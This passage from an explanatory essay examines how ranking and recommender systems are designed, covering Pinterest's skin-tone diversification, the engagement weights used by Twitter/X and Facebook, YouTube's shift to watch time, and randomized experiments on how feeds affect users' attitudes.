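Privacy is another reason for companies to keep less data. Under the legal principle of data minimisation, an organisation should process only the personal data it needs. According to *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025), nobody has yet properly worked out how to apply this to recommender systems, which use clicks, purchases, locations and much else. Larson et al. (2017) questioned the assumption that more training data is always better, and proposed that researchers routinely analyse how much they need. Such an analysis could show, for example, that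 a third year of viewing history improves accuracy by 0.2%. Whether that makes the third year "necessary" depends on how one weighs slightly better film suggestions against keeping a record of what people watched three years ago.

### Which attributes the model may use

Engineers also decide which information about each user and item the model can use. Some teams now hand-pick very little of it, and X has removed hand-made features from its ranking model, but the team still chooses which records the model receives. A team might leave out gender or age to try to treat people equally.

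Leaving a sensitive attribute such as gender out of the data often fails because other data reveal it. In *Predicting user demographics from music listening information* (2018), Krismayer, Schedl and colleagues tried to predict Last.fm users' age, gender and nationality from their listening. They report that a single listening event was enough to do better than guessing the most common answer for everyone. That is a weak baseline, but a real service has thousands of events for some users. A model without a gender field can still treat men and women differently by responding to the artists they play.

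Leaving out a user attribute such as gender or country also makes it harder to find differences in results between groups. Neophytou and colleagues could compare results by gender and country only because the datasets included them. A company can store such data for checking and keep them out of the ranking model, but it then holds sensitive information that could leak. It can also record an attribute of the item instead of the user, as Pinterest did.

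### How Pinterest changed its results

Pinterest is a service where people search for and save images, often for ideas about clothes, hair or weddings. In 2018 the company told Quartz that its results for hairstyle ideas had been "broken", and that users were asking why they saw only white women. People had been working around the problem by adding words to their searches. Netimperative reported that year that nearly 60% of the top 100 terms in skin-related searches named a tone, such as "dark skin". Users whose skin tone already filled the results had less need to specify it.

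In 2018 Pinterest let users narrow beauty searches by choosing a range of skin tones. This helped people find what they wanted, but only if they used the filter. From 2020 the company also changed the default results. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team did this and what they measured.

A computer-vision model estimates the range of skin tones visible in each image. The engineers use this estimate when assembling fashion and beauty results, but they don't feed it into the models that predict relevance or clicks, and they don't try to predict the user's ethnicity. Their main measure is simple:

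diversity = searches whose top results include every skin-tone range ÷ all searches

Images with no visible skin don't count.

At first the engineers used a "round-robin" method. They sorted eligible images into a separate list for each range, then took the best remaining image from each list in turn. This spreads the ranges evenly but ignores how much relevance each swap costs. They later replaced it with a method called a determinantal point process, which builds the results one image at a time. Each time, it picks the image with the highest value of

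2θ × utility + log(determinant of the similarity matrix)

Utility is the image's original ranking score. The determinant is larger when the chosen images differ more from each other, and θ sets how much weight utility gets relative to variety.

Suppose the system has placed one image and is choosing between two candidates for the next place. Candidate A has a utility of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first image, while B has a utility of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1. For two images, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their similarity, so the variety term is log 0.19 = −1.66 for A and log 0.99 = −0.01 for B. Each candidate's score is 2θ times its utility plus its variety term. With θ at 1, A scores 1.6 − 1.66 = −0.06 and B scores 1.2 − 0.01 = 1.19, so B wins. With θ at 5, A wins by 6.34 to 5.99. The engineers can tune θ by experiment.

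Re-ranking can only reorder the images that reach it, so the engineers also changed the earlier stage that gathers candidates. For searches, they required a minimum share of candidates to come from under-represented ranges where enough existed. For shopping recommendations, they reserved places for the best matches in each range.

Round-robin raised the diversity measure for searches by 250% in a 2020 experiment and also increased engagement. For related products the rise was 270%, with no clear effect on engagement. One version of the feed for new users raised the measure by 650%. The paper doesn't give the starting figures, but the measure can't exceed 100%, and a rise of 650% multiplies the starting figure by 7.5. At most 13% of new users' feeds can therefore have included every range near the top under the old system. The same reasoning gives at most 29% for searches.

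In related products, the newer method slightly reduced diversity compared with round-robin, but the proportion of users who bought something rose by 1.3%, and clicks and saves rose by more than 5%. Pinterest released the newer method to everyone, which suggests that it valued both representation and sales. If it had cared only about sales, it might have used neither method.

In 2023 Pinterest extended the approach to body type. According to Axios' *Pinterest taps AI to give bigger bodies more visibility* (2023), staff first reviewed thousands of images by hand, then used neural networks to classify the rest. Pinterest (2023) said the technology covered more than five billion images and would affect women's fashion and wedding content. The company's chief product officer said representation in American women's fashion searches had improved "by five times" (CNN, 2023), while Engadget reported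 an improvement of more than four times. Both figures are less informative than the skin-tone results, because the engineers published the formula and experiments behind those.

### Mirrors and corrections

Pinterest's original results partly reflected the supply of images, because the world produces more pictures of thin white women and the system passed them on. Silva and colleagues note that no ranking method can make up for images that aren't in the collection.

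Pinterest already had images showing a wider range of skin tones, or re-ranking could not have raised the diversity measure so much, but the old system placed them lower. When engineers moved them up in related products, users also engaged with a wider range of skin tones, so the old click data had partly recorded what Pinterest chose to show.

Recommender systems can also change the patterns they learn from. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) points out that they do not always pass on every pattern in their data, so researchers have to measure their output. In the film experiment with white men, favouritism too small to detect in the choices became clear in the rankings. Recommender systems also help determine which behaviour they reflect. Anyone who relies on the mirror argument therefore needs to show that their particular system reflects its users accurately.

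A more serious worry is that an engineer who corrects the data replaces its slant with her own. Sandler (2023) noted in *Pinterest's new body technology aims to increase plus-size representation* that Pinterest's changes apply whether or not a user asked for them. Somebody decided how many skin-tone ranges to use, and that fashion results should show all of them but home-decor results need not. The scale for measuring skin tone is also a choice. Google's *A closer look at the research* warns that a test for darker skin tones proves little if the scale doesn't represent most people who have them.

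Round-robin also gives each range an equal turn, whatever its share of the population or of the available images. Designers could instead match the country's population, or the people who search for a particular style. These targets would produce different pages in Nigeria and Norway, and designers can't tell from the data which is fairest.

Pinterest's old ranking also gave some people more visibility than others, so keeping it would still have been a choice about whom to favour. Not every correction is a good one, but Pinterest's case is fairly strong because users had complained, the company tested the effect on relevance, and it limited the change to subjects where people's appearance matters. The case would be much weaker if engineers had privately decided that users should admire different clothes.

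Average engagement can't show whether everyone was content, because a few people may have found the new results less useful while many others found them better. Pinterest (2024) announced a tool that lets users choose body-type ranges, which gives people who were less happy with the results some say in what they see.

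## Choosing what to predict and how much each action counts

Pinterest's engineers had to set θ, the number that controls how much relevance counts against variety. A social network's ranking formula has a similar number, or weight, for every action the model predicts. These weights work like exchange rates. If a reply has a weight of 10 and a like has a weight of 1, a rise of one percentage point in a post's chance of a reply offsets a fall of 10 points in its chance of a like. No market sets these rates, so someone at the company has to choose them.

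Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking, because doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the posts in the same order. Doubling only the weight on replies moves posts that people reply to up the ranking, relative to posts they enjoy without replying.

### Twitter's exchange rates

Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023. In a commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan called this the first time a major social media platform had revealed such a formula. The company put the weights in a file separate from the code it released that spring, because staff changed them too often to keep them in the code. It soon revised that file.

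*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an analysis of the released code, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then responded to. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −74 for negative feedback, such as telling Twitter that a post is unwelcome, and −369 for reporting a post.

Suppose a user could see a friend's photograph of a new baby (post A) or a stranger's opinion about parking charges (post B). The model predicts that she is more likely to like the baby and more likely to answer the stranger:

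| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if both weights are 1 | Score with Twitter's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.185 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.425 |

With equal weights, post A, about the baby, ranks first. With Twitter's weights, post A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185 and post B, about parking charges, scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.425, so post B ranks first. The predictions are the same in both cases, but the second order is better for someone who uses Twitter to argue about local politics and worse for someone who opened the app to see the baby.

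If the model also predicts a 0.4% chance that she will give post B negative feedback, post B's score drops by 74 × 0.004 = 0.296 to 0.129, and the baby post ranks first again. A chance of about 0.32%, or roughly one in 300, would have been enough to cancel post B's lead. In effect, Twitter had decided that avoiding one annoyed reader was worth giving up five or six replies.

### Why a large weight can have a small effect

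In August 2026 X published a newer set of weights, in which a like was weighted 0.5 and a report −234. The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that a particular viewer will take that action, rather than counting likes and reports that have already happened. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. People divided one weight by the other and mistakenly concluded that a single report cancels out 468 likes. X added a correction to its code the next day, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the release.

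If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a typical post and a chance of reporting it that is a thousand times lower (0.002%), the like term adds 0.01 to the post's score and the report term subtracts 0.0047. So the report term is typically less than half the size of the like term, although its weight is 468 times larger.

A weight therefore combines a correction for how rare an action is with a judgement about how much it matters. According to Twitter's notes on the 2023 formula, the company originally chose the weights so that each kind of action contributed about equally to the average score, then adjusted them from time to time to improve its metrics. X said in August that it wanted people to be able to work out for themselves "whether the system is fair", according to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026). They would need the average probabilities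 as well as the weights, because they can't separate the correction from the judgement without knowing how common each action is.

A team that starts with equal contributions is also making a judgement, because it assumes that likes and reports should have about the same influence on a typical score. Another team might think a report deserves ten times as much influence, since it can mean that somebody has received a threat.

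### The code X released in 2026

X published new ranking code on 20 January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought the code would do little to help anyone understand how X works. A larger release followed on 15 May.

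In the README, the description that accompanies the May code, X (2026) lists fifteen predictions. Eleven are welcome actions:

- liking, replying to, reposting, quoting or sharing the post;
- clicking on it, expanding a photo, watching a video or dwelling on the post;
- visiting the author's profile or following the author.

The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The formula is still a weighted sum, with positive weights for the welcome actions and negative weights for these four, but the README doesn't give their values. Readers could see that a reply counted in a post's favour, but not how much it counted compared with a like.

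The August release filled this gap. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that it included the parameters for weighting different signals. Antipov lists the main ones, and the 2023 weights give something to compare them with:

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote, or send in a direct message | none | 5 |
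| Follow the author | none | 4 |
| Share by copying the link | none | 20 |
| Open an outside link | none | 0.2 |
| "Not interested" | −74 for all negative feedback | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | | −58.8 |
| Block the author | | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

A reply had 27 times the weight of a like in 2023 and 10 times in 2026. X may have decided that replies matter less, or its new model may predict more of them, but the table doesn't show which. The published weights may also be out of date, since Musk announced two further changes in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Nobody outside the company can confirm that X uses the published weights.

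### What people still decide when a model learns from behaviour

X says in the README that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A feature is a fact that engineers prepare for the model, such as how often a user has liked a certain author's posts in the past month. The new model instead learns what matters in a user's history. People still decide how much a reply counts, even though X now predicts replies differently.

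They also decide what to predict. All fifteen items in the May list are actions a viewer takes on X. None of them records whether a post was true, or whether the viewer was glad an hour later to have read it. If a post mocks a named person, that person's distress affects the score only if viewers are likely to dislike the post enough to mute, block or report.

Even a simple action, such as dwelling on a post, needs a definition. X predicts both whether a viewer will dwell and for how long. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, reports that the yes-or-no prediction has a weight of zero and each predicted second has a weight of 0.004, so X now slightly rewards longer pauses. The 2023 formula apparently ignored dwelling, and Narayanan praised it for that. People slow down to stare at a car crash, and he thought rewarding pauses would spread trashy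 posts that nobody would choose to share.

The low weight on outside links affects publishers. A newspaper posts a link so that people will open the article, but an expected reply counts 25 times as much as an expected click on the link. Part of that gap may correct for replies being rarer than clicks. The rest favours X over the newspaper, because it helps keep readers on X.

X then adjusts the sum with hand-written rules. It cuts a post's score by 25% if the user doesn't follow the author. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and later posts never keep less than 25%. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. Each rule has an obvious purpose but also clearly disadvantages someone. The last one, for example, helps newcomers but pushes down the author whose post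 would otherwise have been fifteenth.

Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, describes how a trained model can have a slant that appears in no line of code, because it has learned that provocative posts get more reactions. Earlier versions of X's code, by contrast, openly contained some preferences, such as special treatment of Musk's posts. Removing hand-made features can therefore make a system's values harder to find without eliminating them.

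Replies are a good example because people reply to insults as well as to friends. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) covered research on this in August. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, meaning posts designed to anger them. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes him as saying that X fixed this with a "15x boost" to the reply prediction on friends' posts. The published code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which would make the boost fourfold. X kept the same proxy but gave it more weight on friends' posts, where a reply is less likely to be a quarrel.

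### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had faced the same problem years earlier. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that News Feed would shift its focus from relevant content to "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that using social media to connect with people we care about can be good for us, while passively reading articles and watching videos may not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but said the time would be better spent.

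Another reason appears in internal documents that The Wall Street Journal obtained from Frances Haugen, a former product manager, and described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and people were writing fewer original posts. Some staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook. A company can want its users to talk to each other both because it is good for them and because it keeps them on the site.

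Staff turned the aim into points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on how closely the two people were connected. Before multipliers, 1,000 likes earned 1,000 points and 40 substantial comments earned 1,200. Those 40 comments could come from a birthday greeting or a furious argument. Although the metric's name included the word "meaningful", the points measured how much people interacted, not whether the interaction was meaningful.

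Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was doing best, and gave the example of a BuzzFeed post about things that white people say. Political parties in Europe told Facebook's researchers that they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. A party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own negativity, but the team also had a reason to watch closely what Facebook rewarded.

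Data scientists at Facebook warned in internal memos that the approach was having unhealthy side effects on politics and news, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. One proposed remedy was to stop boosting posts that the model predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health topics in 2020. According to an internal account of a meeting that April, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change to everything else if that meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, the metric that was supposed to represent users' well-being.

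*Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"* (The Washington Post, 2021) reports that, starting in 2017, Facebook gave all its emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the value of a like because it believed that posts with many reactions kept people interested. An employee asked at the time whether favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

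Facebook lowered the weight of reactions in steps. In September 2020 it set the angry reaction to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were no less active on Facebook. The old weight was meant to increase engagement but had apparently added little.

A Facebook spokesman told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, so the company had a team to look for such abuse. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

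The spokesman's reply is a fair answer to anyone who blames the 2018 change for polarisation in general, but not to the narrower complaint that staff had reported a specific side effect and the company left much of the formula in place for years. Backstrom's reply comes closer to answering that complaint, but the Polish party was responding to how much the formula counted each action, not abusing the system.

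### From clicks to viewing time

A company can also count time instead of actions. YouTube originally favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it began to favour watch time, reasoning that people soon leave a video that has tricked them. YouTube kept the change even though views immediately fell by 20%, according to a 2021 post on the company's blog by Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of recommendations.

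Watch time was a better proxy than clicks, but Goodrow acknowledged that people don't value every hour equally. Someone might stay up late watching random videos when she could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued" watch time. Few people answer the surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given.

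### When users want two different things

A person who stays up watching videos and regrets it in the morning has acted on a preference that conflicts with another they hold. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this conflict mathematically, using the idea from psychology that people have an impulsive "System 1" and a reflective "System 2". Each item in a feed has one value for System 1 and another for System 2. If the next item appeals to System 1, the user continues. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether continuing is better than doing something else.

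In a simplified version with invented numbers, a woman opens an app to catch up with friends. The first ten posts are each worth 2 units to her after allowing for her time. The rest are worthless, and each takes 1 unit of time that she could have spent elsewhere. After the tenth post and each later one, she continues on impulse with probability p. Otherwise she stops to think, and leaves. On average she reads p ÷ (1 − p) worthless posts.

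| Version of the feed | Worthwhile posts | p | Posts read, on average | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 50% | 11 | 19 |
| More tempting | 10 | 90% | 19 | 11 |
| Extremely tempting | 10 | 96% | 34 | −4 |
| Better posts | 20 | 50% | 21 | 39 |

Making the feed more tempting raises the number of posts a user reads from 11 to 19 and lowers her benefit from 19 to 11. Making the posts better raises the number she reads from 11 to 21 and doubles her benefit. An engineer who sees only the number of posts read can hardly tell the two changes apart and would only slightly prefer the better posts. If p were 92%, she would read more posts in the tempting version, and the engineer would choose that one.

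The extremely tempting feed leaves her worse off than if she had never opened the app. If she realises this while System 2 is in charge, she will delete the app, and her engagement will drop to zero. The risk of losing unhappy users, which companies sometimes cite as a safeguard, protects users only partly. At a p of 90%, she is still better off with the app than without it, so she has no reason to leave, even though the original version was much better for her.

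According to Kleinberg and colleagues, raising engagement helps the user if System 1 and System 2 mostly agree about a type of content. They may agree about chess lessons but not about celebrity quarrels. A team needs some evidence from outside the click log to tell whether they agree about the content in its own feed.

One way to get such evidence is to ask people. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished between news that draws engagement and news that an ideal feed should put first. They weighed trustworthiness against relevance, looked for a balance of perspectives, and tended to judge the feed as a whole. A formula that scores one post at a time cannot judge a whole feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted in their feeds, and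 a language model labelled how strongly each post expressed them. Ranking posts by those values produced an order uncorrelated with that of the participants' engagement-based feeds, which favoured individualistic values.

This does not necessarily mean that the engagement feeds were wrong. A football result expresses hardly any values, so a ranking by values will put it low even for a keen supporter. People may also describe a feed they wish they enjoyed. Some of the young adults were partly thinking about what *others* should see, which is a reasonable concern but separate from what they wanted to read themselves.

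### The case for engagement

Companies still have good reason to use engagement data, because it is plentiful. A survey of a few thousand users provides little information about an obscure hobby with 200 followers, so a model trained only on survey answers would serve those 200 people badly.

Engagement is also hard to fake at scale. One person with a few fake accounts can produce fake likes, but copying the varied behaviour of millions of real users is much harder. Designers can make it harder still. According to Antipov, X says that reactions mainly affect recommendations to people who behave similarly, and that negative reactions count only when the post appeared in the viewer's home feed. So a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should have little effect on its ranking. However, engagement is much easier to provoke than to fake. Real people wrote the arguments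 in the comments under the Polish party's posts.

The strongest reason to rely on behaviour is moral. If a company stops treating what people do as evidence of what they want, somebody has to decide what is good for them, and engineers in California have no special authority to decide that a bus driver in Leeds should watch fewer wrestling videos. Relying on behaviour at least treats the driver's choices as his own. A company that overrides them can easily impose its staff's tastes in the name of well-being.

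This is a good argument against replacing users' judgement with experts', but a weaker defence of any particular formula. Users didn't choose to make a comment worth 30 likes, and most of them never knew about it. Experts also aren't the only alternative, because the reflective wishes in Kleinberg and colleagues' model belong to the user too. A company can ask the bus driver whether he is happy with his evenings, and if he says yes, it should keep the wrestling in his recommendations. Surveys and behaviour have different faults, so it makes sense to use behaviour for the volume of data it provides and surveys to check that it still means what the team assumes.

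### Clicks and purchases in an online shop

In *Clicks Versus Conversion*, Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025) tested how much the choice of prediction matters when a company's aim is simply to sell things. They experimented on the "similar items" panel on the product pages of Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss online retailer. They trained three versions of a ranking model, one to predict whether a customer would click on an item, one whether the customer would add it to the cart, and one whether the customer would buy it. All three used the same kinds of input, and each was trained on three million displayed items. A fourth group of customers saw items ranked without a model, by how often people viewed them in the same visit as the original product.

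The test ran for twelve days in the spring of 2025, and each group saw the panel about 1.8 million times. The purchase model raised the value of goods sold more than five times as much as the click model did, although clicks fell slightly. The click model didn't increase clicks significantly, probably because the simple ordering already captured what people tend to click on. Weiss and colleagues note that changing the objective took only a few lines of code.

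The result also weakens the argument for using engagement data because it is plentiful. The shop has far more clicks than purchases, but extra click data no longer improved the click model. A small shop with few sales might still have no choice but to rely on clicks. The experiment covers one company and one short period, though Weiss and colleagues report that earlier tests at the shop had similar results.

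Customers may have gained as well, since a purchase is stronger evidence than a click that someone found what she was looking for. But people also buy things on impulse, and the reported results don't include returns or later satisfaction. Ratings and traffic counted for more in the click model, while past sales counted for more in the purchase model, which could favour established products over new ones. Customers discovered products that were new to them about equally often in every group. But a lamp that is new to a customer may have been a bestseller for years, so this result doesn't show how the change affected the makers of newly listed products.

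## What experiments show about the effects of ranking choices

The Swiss retailer could count what each version of its panel sold. It is harder to find out whether a ranking changes how people feel or what they believe, because people who use different feeds also differ in other ways. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that people who used X's chronological feed in 2023 were slightly older than those on the ranked feed, more likely to have a degree and more likely to read hard news on X. A difference between the two groups' views on the war in Ukraine might therefore have nothing to do with the feed. Researchers avoid this problem by assigning people to feeds at random, or by showing the same person posts from both.

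Many of these experiments report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to ahead of about 54 of them.

### What people see

Some of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts X would show them in each feed. A language model then labelled the posts:

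| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With a conservative leaning | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With a liberal leaning | 32.0% | 33.0% |

News organisations' share fell by more than half, a much bigger change than the shift in political balance. Posts in the ranked feed also averaged nearly five times as many likes.

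In a 2020 experiment, Facebook's ranked feed contained less content from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed, but more uncivil posts. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give randomly chosen volunteers in the United States a chronological feed for three months around the presidential election, while other volunteers kept the ranked feed. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, content from untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of Facebook feeds on average, and the chronological order raised that share by 68.8%, to roughly 4.4%. It reduced the share of uncivil posts by 43%, from 3.2% to about 1.8%.

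Facebook's ranked feed may have been unusually reliable during those months. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, some meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped the experiment. Some of the ranked feed's advantage may therefore have come from measures that Facebook later withdrew. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of these changes took effect or what each one did.

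### Whether people want what they see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 study of 806 American Twitter users. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets from the ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

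Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger than the chronological tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (by 0.24). They made readers feel worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own. Readers felt angrier but also happier, so the ranking seems to have favoured emotional tweets in general. Among political tweets, it amplified anger much more than any other emotion.

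Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they were shown. By this measure, they liked the ranked selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the ranking raised engagement while showing people political tweets they said they wanted less.

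Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant from the roughly twenty tweets that person had judged. They gave a tweet 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. These feeds contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking, and they made people happier.

In feeds ranked by what readers said they wanted, nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The feeds became less partisan mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. A drawback of ranking this way is therefore that it could give people a more comfortable feed in which they rarely see posts from the other side.

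This complicates the lesson from Agan and colleagues' Facebook audit, in which people's stated preferences favoured their own race less than their behaviour did. Far more people are ashamed of avoiding friends of another race than of avoiding posts by the other party. So asking users to reflect on their preferences will correct only the prejudices they disapprove of.

The small pool of tweets may have exaggerated the problem. About half of the pool came from the engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. Many tweets also tied because there were only three possible scores, and Milli and colleagues at first broke these ties at random. When they put the less hostile tweet first instead, the feed contained much less hostility towards the other side without showing people more tweets from their own.

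Participants rated each tweet immediately, so we can't tell from these results whether their views had changed a month later. Researchers have to change people's feeds for longer to learn that.

### Switching a ranked feed on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 active X users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Roughly 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and about half of these switched to the ranked one. The other 3,800 or so had been using the ranked feed, and about half of these switched to the chronological one. This gave the researchers two experiments, one on switching the ranking on and another on switching it off:

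| Outcome, in standard deviations | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative political attitudes | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | no effect | no effect |

The attitude index combines questions about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Among people who started on the chronological feed, about 20% of those who stayed there thought the investigations were unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33% to 41%. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, though the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

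Removing ranking doesn't reverse its effect on people's opinions, perhaps because they still follow accounts they found through it. Suppose a woman on the chronological feed follows her friends and a local newspaper. Researchers switch her to the ranked feed, which shows her posts by a conservative activist she has never heard of. She likes them and follows him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts, because that feed shows everything from the accounts she follows.

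The researchers found evidence of this among participants who shared their account names. Of those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who switched to the ranked feed followed any conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. People who moved off the ranked feed barely changed the accounts they followed, so the ranking had already altered what their chronological feeds would contain.

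The accounts people followed could plausibly explain the results, but the experiment doesn't prove that they do. Only about 550 people who started on the chronological feed shared their account names. People who had deliberately chosen that feed may also have reacted differently to the ranked one because of some unmeasured trait, although adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences left the results much the same. The half of the experiment that tested switching the ranked feed off was the larger one, and its estimated effect was close to zero, so too little data alone doesn't explain the lack of an effect.

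According to Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, the communication researcher Judith Möller called the experiment very careful and its effects small. She thinks the experiment confirms that media content affects how people assess issues, but doesn't show that such content can fundamentally change their political attitudes. That fits the results, which showed a change in opinions about current events but not in party loyalty.

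The experiment compared two complete feeds, so it can't show which part of the ranking caused the shift. The ranked feed added posts from strangers, promoted some posts from followed accounts and hid others. The conservative tilt could have come from the choice of sources, the large weight on replies, or something the model had learned from past behaviour. X could identify the cause by changing one part at a time.

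The result also doesn't show that anyone at X wanted users to become more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's ranking, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company. A tilt can evidently arise without Musk, but we can't infer from this what X's staff intended in 2023. X has since replaced its ranking model and changed its weights, so the 2023 results may not apply to its present feed.

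### Why Facebook's experiment found no change in attitudes

Volunteers who moved to a chronological feed in 2020 spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and Instagram than those who kept the ranked feed. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in their polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

Guess and colleagues' finding on Facebook is compatible with the results from X. Facebook had ranked its feed for years, so they could only test what happens when people leave a ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues also found no change in attitudes when people on X made that switch. The X experiment also moved people onto a ranked feed. To repeat that part, Facebook would need users who had never had a ranked feed or had avoided one for some time, and there are probably few of them.

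The platforms also differ in how much political content they showed. It made up about 13.5% of participants' Facebook feeds in 2020 and nearly half of the X feeds in 2023, although the researchers classified it in different ways. Reordering a feed with little political content is less likely to change anyone's politics. And if Meta's emergency measures made the ranked feed less inflammatory than usual, the comparison may not reflect harm that the ordinary ranking would cause.

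Still, other experiments from the same collaboration make the Facebook result hard to dismiss. The researchers removed reshared posts from some people's feeds, which cut political news by more than half, and found no significant effect on polarisation, though people ended up knowing less about the news. In another experiment, they reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, again with no measurable effect on attitudes. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a further group saw about 70% less content from untrustworthy sources for several months. Attitudes didn't measurably change, even among people who had been seeing a lot of that content.

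Meta's involvement is a reason for some caution. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, judged the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). The academics had the final say over what they published, so the worry is mainly about which questions they could ask. All the experiments also changed only the feeds of individual volunteers. If Facebook changed everyone's feed, politicians and publishers might write different posts, and these studies could not detect the effect of those changes.

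### Moving particular kinds of post

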